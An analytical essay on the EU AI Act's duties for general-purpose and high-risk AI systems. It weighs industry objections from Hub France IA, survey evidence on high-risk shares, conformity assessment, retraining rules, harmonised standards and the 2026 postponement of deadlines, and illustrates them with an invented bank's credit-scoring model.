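The AI Act group at Hub France IA replied that the developers of a pre-trained model cannot consider every use. Several contributors may have built it and published it as open source, and they may never learn who has installed it. Human oversight, for example, means something different in a hospital and in a recruitment office, so developers can hardly design it without knowing where the model will be used. The governments' text let suppliers avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses, but only in good faith, and they had to act if a customer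 ignored the exclusion. The group thought this reversed the burden of proof and could turn a presumption into a general obligation. It wanted duties that varied with the supplier's situation, so that start-ups would not face the same constraints as large firms.

The banks had raised the problem as buyers in 2021. They thought a company building on someone else's model should not have to verify that model's compliance, and asked what the original supplier would have to contribute. Both groups had a point, because the supplier knows how it trained the model and the buyer knows what the system is for.

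The final Act divides the duties along roughly those lines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also prepare technical documentation and give the companies that build on its model the information they need, although many open-source models are exempt from these two duties. None of these duties requires the provider to predict what its customers will do.

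Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (those that could cause harm on a large scale), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can estimate this number before it has any customers, commonly by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of units of text in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion units of text would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold.

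The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider has to assign to people within the company: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Banks already divide the work similarly among a model's owner, its reviewers and the internal auditors.

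The Hub was therefore right that duties designed for one use fit these models badly. But a developer who cannot foresee how a customer will use a model can still test whether it helps people break into computer systems.

The objection about excluded uses remains partly unresolved. A company that sells a ready-made general-purpose system, rather than the underlying model, may still have its system classified as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring exclusions to be clear and consistent across all relevant documentation. A supplier that advertises its assistant for recruitment might therefore not avoid the classification by forbidding that use in its terms of service. That seems fair, because a supplier can foresee a use it advertises.

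### How many systems are high-risk?

The debate over the law's burdens depends partly on how many systems must bear them. In 2021, the Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The 2023 position paper cites Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) as a warning that the law could make Europe less competitive and reduce investment there. Andreas Liebl and Till Klein of appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, wrote the survey with help from six national AI associations. Soulié-Fogelman is one of the two contributors listed for the Hub.

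The survey covered 113 start-ups in six countries and 15 venture capital firms. It put the share of start-ups with a high-risk system at 33–50%, and 45% considered their system general-purpose. About half expected the law to slow their AI development, while about 16% expected it to help their business. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development is 16% in the summary but around 12% in the body of the survey. Among the investors, 73% (about eleven firms) expected European start-ups to become less competitive.

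In a random sample of 113 start-ups, the margin of error around 33% would be about nine percentage points, so chance alone would not explain the gap between 33% and 15%. But Liebl and Klein do not describe the sample as random, and start-ups worried about the law had more reason to answer. The associations behind the survey were also campaigning for narrower criteria. The start-ups classified themselves, using a draft of the law that later changed. About a third had not studied the law before the survey, and Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they did not control for how well respondents understood it.

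*Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, avoids self-classification. Researchers collected 2,451 use cases from the public descriptions of 628 German start-ups. They classified these under the final Act with the help of a language model, and legal experts reviewed the results. Of the 559 start-ups that the researchers could classify, 142 (25.4%) had a high-risk use. Depending on how many of the other 69 had one, the share for all 628 lies between 23% and 34%.

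The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German start-ups. But the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas this study counts a start-up as high-risk if any of its uses is. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451 uses, which is within the Commission's range. The true share could be much higher, but the 25.4% figure does not show that the Commission was wrong. The researchers also ignored the exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks, which probably makes their figure too high.

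The study provides early evidence about the predicted damage to investment. By July 2024, start-ups with high-risk uses had raised an average of €7.16 million, compared with €5.66 million for those in the low-risk class. Investors provided that money before the high-risk duties applied, so we cannot tell from these figures how they will react once start-ups have to comply.

### The case for duties before release

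The banks' alternative was to judge more systems by how people use them. That works when mistakes come to light, but wrongful rejections in lending rarely do, because the bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and the applicant does not know how the model treated others. A right to sue is of little use to applicants who cannot tell that anything went wrong. The European Commission justifies the high-risk status of credit scoring by saying that a score often decides who gets access to essential services, and that the danger of discrimination is particularly high.

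The need to preserve evidence is another reason to act early. The banking group itself pointed out that some requirements cannot be met retroactively for systems already in use. If nobody logged a decision or documented the training data at the time, a court order cannot produce those records later. This is a good reason both to exempt some old systems and to require new ones to keep records from the start.

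These two reasons justify asking a provider to test for foreseeable harm, correct what it finds and keep the evidence, all of which it can do before release. They don't justify asking for perfect data or a model without bias. Drift and misuse justify further duties once the system is in use.

Even these duties achieve little if nobody checks what providers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on the most capable models. They argued that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking reported test results. By November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent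 safety incidents, including how each had changed its safety practices in response.

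## Showing compliance through standards and certification

For most high-risk systems, the provider is the first to check whether it has complied with the AI Act. The Act follows a method that the European Commission traces back to 1985, in which legislators write general requirements for products and standards bodies supply the technical detail.

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but it does not tell the invented bank which measure of accuracy to use or how to record the result. The Commission therefore asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. According to *Standard Setting* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a joint committee of experts called JTC 21 prepares the draft, which then goes through an enquiry and a vote before publication. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites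 the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the bank's system has to show what is wrong with it. The bank may use another method, but then it has to justify that method. The European Commission notes in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption covers only what the standard covers. A bank that follows a standard on logging, for example, gets no presumption that its system meets the law's requirements on bias.

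The last step is the conformity assessment. The provider or a notified body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, meaning the provider's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online edition of the Act, gives the rules for each type of system.

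| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

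The Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, when suitable standards are missing. It can also extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III if it finds that self-assessment protects people poorly and that there are enough notified bodies.

A bank will therefore rarely need a notified body for its AI. Its credit-scoring system does not require one. The banking group also listed face, voice and fingerprint recognition for customers logging in, but the final Act does not class a system as high-risk if it only confirms that people are who they claim to be.

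### When retraining makes a new system

Hub France IA's banking group asked in *Questions sur la proposition de la Commission européenne pour la réglementation* (2021) whether retraining a model is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. Banks plan for retraining because incoming data drift. The group warned that if every retraining needed an assessment, companies would retrain less often and the less accurate models would harm customers. For systems that continue to learn, the 2021 draft exempted changes that the provider had determined in advance. The group saw that this encouraged providers to describe future changes broadly, and asked how a certifier would judge the limits of such a description.

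The final Act keeps the exemption and narrows the definition. A change is now substantial only if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This matters to banks because the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes systems that continue to learn as adapting automatically, while the group says most retraining is not automatic. A bank that retrains by hand can rely on the definition instead of the exemption.

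Suppose the invented bank states in its documentation that it will retrain the credit model when defaults among approved loans reach 2.2%, using the same inputs and target. It will release the new version only if recall is at least 65% and women's approval rate is at least 0.80 times men's. A version with 69% recall and a ratio of 0.82 stays within the plan, but if the ratio is 0.74, the bank should correct the model or carry out a new assessment. Using the same model to price life insurance would also require a new assessment because the purpose changes. Adding annual income to the inputs, an idea from the loan officers' notes, is harder to classify. If the plan does not cover new inputs, the need for a new assessment depends on how the change affects accuracy and bias.

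The law leaves many such cases open. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that retrains a recruitment model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well the model performs for different demographic groups. Schnurr, who wrote the paper for a think tank with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

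Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan to retrain "whenever useful" would protect nobody, so a good plan needs numerical limits, like those in the invented bank's plan. But when a provider does its own assessment, no outsider has to approve those limits beforehand. If a notified body has issued a certificate, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to report any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate. The annex sets no deadline for this decision, although the group had asked how long reassessment would take. The EU's general guidance on products does not require new tests of anything the change does not affect.

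The rule works less well when several systems depend on one another. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates its scores within its plan, which makes the alarms less reliable because they depend on the old scores. Patients face a new risk, but neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

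### Field trials and A/B tests

A company may have to try a model on real customers to learn whether it is useful. In an A/B test, it randomly gives some customers the old version and others the new one. The banking group asked how anyone could certify a product in advance when its final form depended on such a test.

The final Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets out a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in those conditions. The provider needs an authority's approval for its test plan and the informed consent of participants, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and may be extended by another six. In its 2023 position paper, Hub France IA welcomed both real-world testing and the consent rule.

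Credit does not fit these conditions well. The invented bank may wait a year or more for a customer to default, so a trial would show it only the early defaults. It also cannot easily reverse a loan that a customer has already spent. Shadow mode avoids the reversal problem, but the bank would not learn whether applicants approved only by the new version would have repaid.

Schnurr finds the law less clear about companies that test updates on selected users of a system already on the market. Counting every such test as a release would make short update cycles very expensive, but counting none would let a provider avoid the rules by calling a release a test.

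### Models from other suppliers

Companies often build on models someone else has trained. The banking group's examples included BERT, a language model, and FaceNet, which recognises faces. A bank cannot document training data it never had, and the group doubted that large technology companies would agree to have their components certified.

Under the final Act, a bank that builds a high-risk system on such a model is the provider of the whole system and has to assess it. The supplier does not need a separate certificate, but must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now names AI models among the components this rule covers. It also covers companies that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. Unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should do this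 with its system, it has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing.

Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt from the duty to sign an agreement. A bank that downloads such a component may have nobody to ask about its training data, and may have to choose a different one.

### Access to training data

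The 2021 draft gave notified bodies full access to training and test data, including remotely. The banking group called remote access an unacceptable security risk and wanted assessors to see only the data of the system in production.

The final Act still allows full access, but only where relevant and only as far as the notified body needs it. Remote access requires security safeguards. Assessors can examine the model itself only after all other reasonable ways of checking it have failed. This is a better solution than the group's, because an assessor limited to production data could not discover that developers had trained a model on the wrong "Défaut" column. For credit scoring, the question arises mainly when a public authority inspects a system under a separate article that grants similar powers.

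### What compliance costs

In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. The banking group put the cost of implementation at €60,000–100,000, or 35–59% of the value. The group treated the Commission's figure as covering only the CE label, although the sentence it quoted refers to the costs of compliance.

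Hub France IA does not explain how the group reached its estimate. It does not list the tasks or the days of work, or say whether the figure is for a company's first system or for every system. The distinction matters because systems can share procedures. Suppose the invented bank spends €80,000 on its first system, including €60,000 on procedures that later systems can reuse. Ten systems would then cost €260,000, or €26,000 each, about 15% of their value. A start-up with a single product would pay 47%. The group also acknowledged that banks' existing audits covered part of what the draft required, so not all of the cost would be new to them.

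If each reassessment cost €5,000, an invented figure, reassessing a system after each of four retrainings would add €20,000 a year, or 12% of the system's value. A clear plan for retraining could therefore save a company more than a cheaper initial assessment would. The 2026 amendments let smaller firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

### The Hub's case for standards

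In its 2023 paper, the Hub's AI Act group wanted standards to settle more of these questions. It objected to the phrases "validation by testing" and "probabilistic thresholds" in the draft because it thought they could be stricter than usual practice. It wanted the law to require only "validation" and leave the technical means to harmonised standards. It also asked for a standard or official guidance to clarify "autonomy" in the definition of AI. For "substantial modification", it suggested a standard, a common specification or advance documentation by the provider.

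The argument is convincing for validation, since a credit model and a system that reads X-rays need different tests. The final Act still kept the requirement to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Providers have some flexibility, because they choose thresholds to suit the system's purpose, such as the invented bank's minimum recall of 65%.

The argument is weaker for autonomy because that term helps determine whether the law applies to a system, so a committee that defined it would in effect be deciding who has to obey the law.

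The group also wanted systems assessed by a notified body outside the EU to be recognised automatically across borders. Within the EU, a notified body's certificate is valid in every member state. The final Act accepts assessors elsewhere only if their country has an agreement with the EU. Without that condition, providers could look abroad for the least demanding assessor.

Hub France IA regretted "the withdrawal of the use of harmonised standards or common specifications" for high-risk systems in the December 2022 text. This complaint is hard to accept as written, because the same part of the paper describes a law that relies on European standards, and the final Act gives those standards a presumption of conformity. The group may have meant a narrower deletion, such as the 2021 draft's requirement that logging functions conform to recognised standards or common specifications, which is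 absent from the final article on logs.

### Public choices in private committees

The 2023 paper notes, without objecting, that this approach moves technical questions to private standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, has criticised this. In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, it cited a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice to argue that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the public should therefore know who writes them. In its view, a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes.

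The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, but they have no vote. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission checks each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object after that, but the Commission cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law. It had also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

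Much of the committee's work, such as choosing a format for logs, involves little politics. But if a standard accepted an approval ratio of 0.80 between women and men, the committee would be deciding how much inequality a bank may leave in place. A safer standard would require providers to measure and justify the ratio, and leave any limit to legislators. Consumer representatives do take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, a European consumer body, contributed to the standard on quality management from the beginning. Even so, large companies can afford to send many more experts.

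### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

EN 18286 is the first standard to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life, and gives providers a clearer way to show that they meet the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17.

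Following EN 18286 does not show that a particular system is accurate or fair, because a bank can have excellent procedures and a poor model. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" is therefore an exaggeration. Other standards are meant to cover risk management, logging and cybersecurity, but iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in July. Such gaps matter most for biometrics, because a provider cannot choose self-assessment until the necessary standards or common specifications exist.

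The delay to the standards also led the EU, which gave the late appointment of national authorities as another reason, to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, but legislators preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around these, though the duties may now begin before all the standards are ready.

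If a provider puts a system into service before the relevant date, the high-risk duties generally apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. The Hub's AI Act group supported this approach in 2023. It spares companies from reconstructing old records, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid improvements. The invented bank could introduce its credit model in November 2027 and keep the same design for years. Each time it retrained the model, someone would have to decide whether the design had changed significantly.
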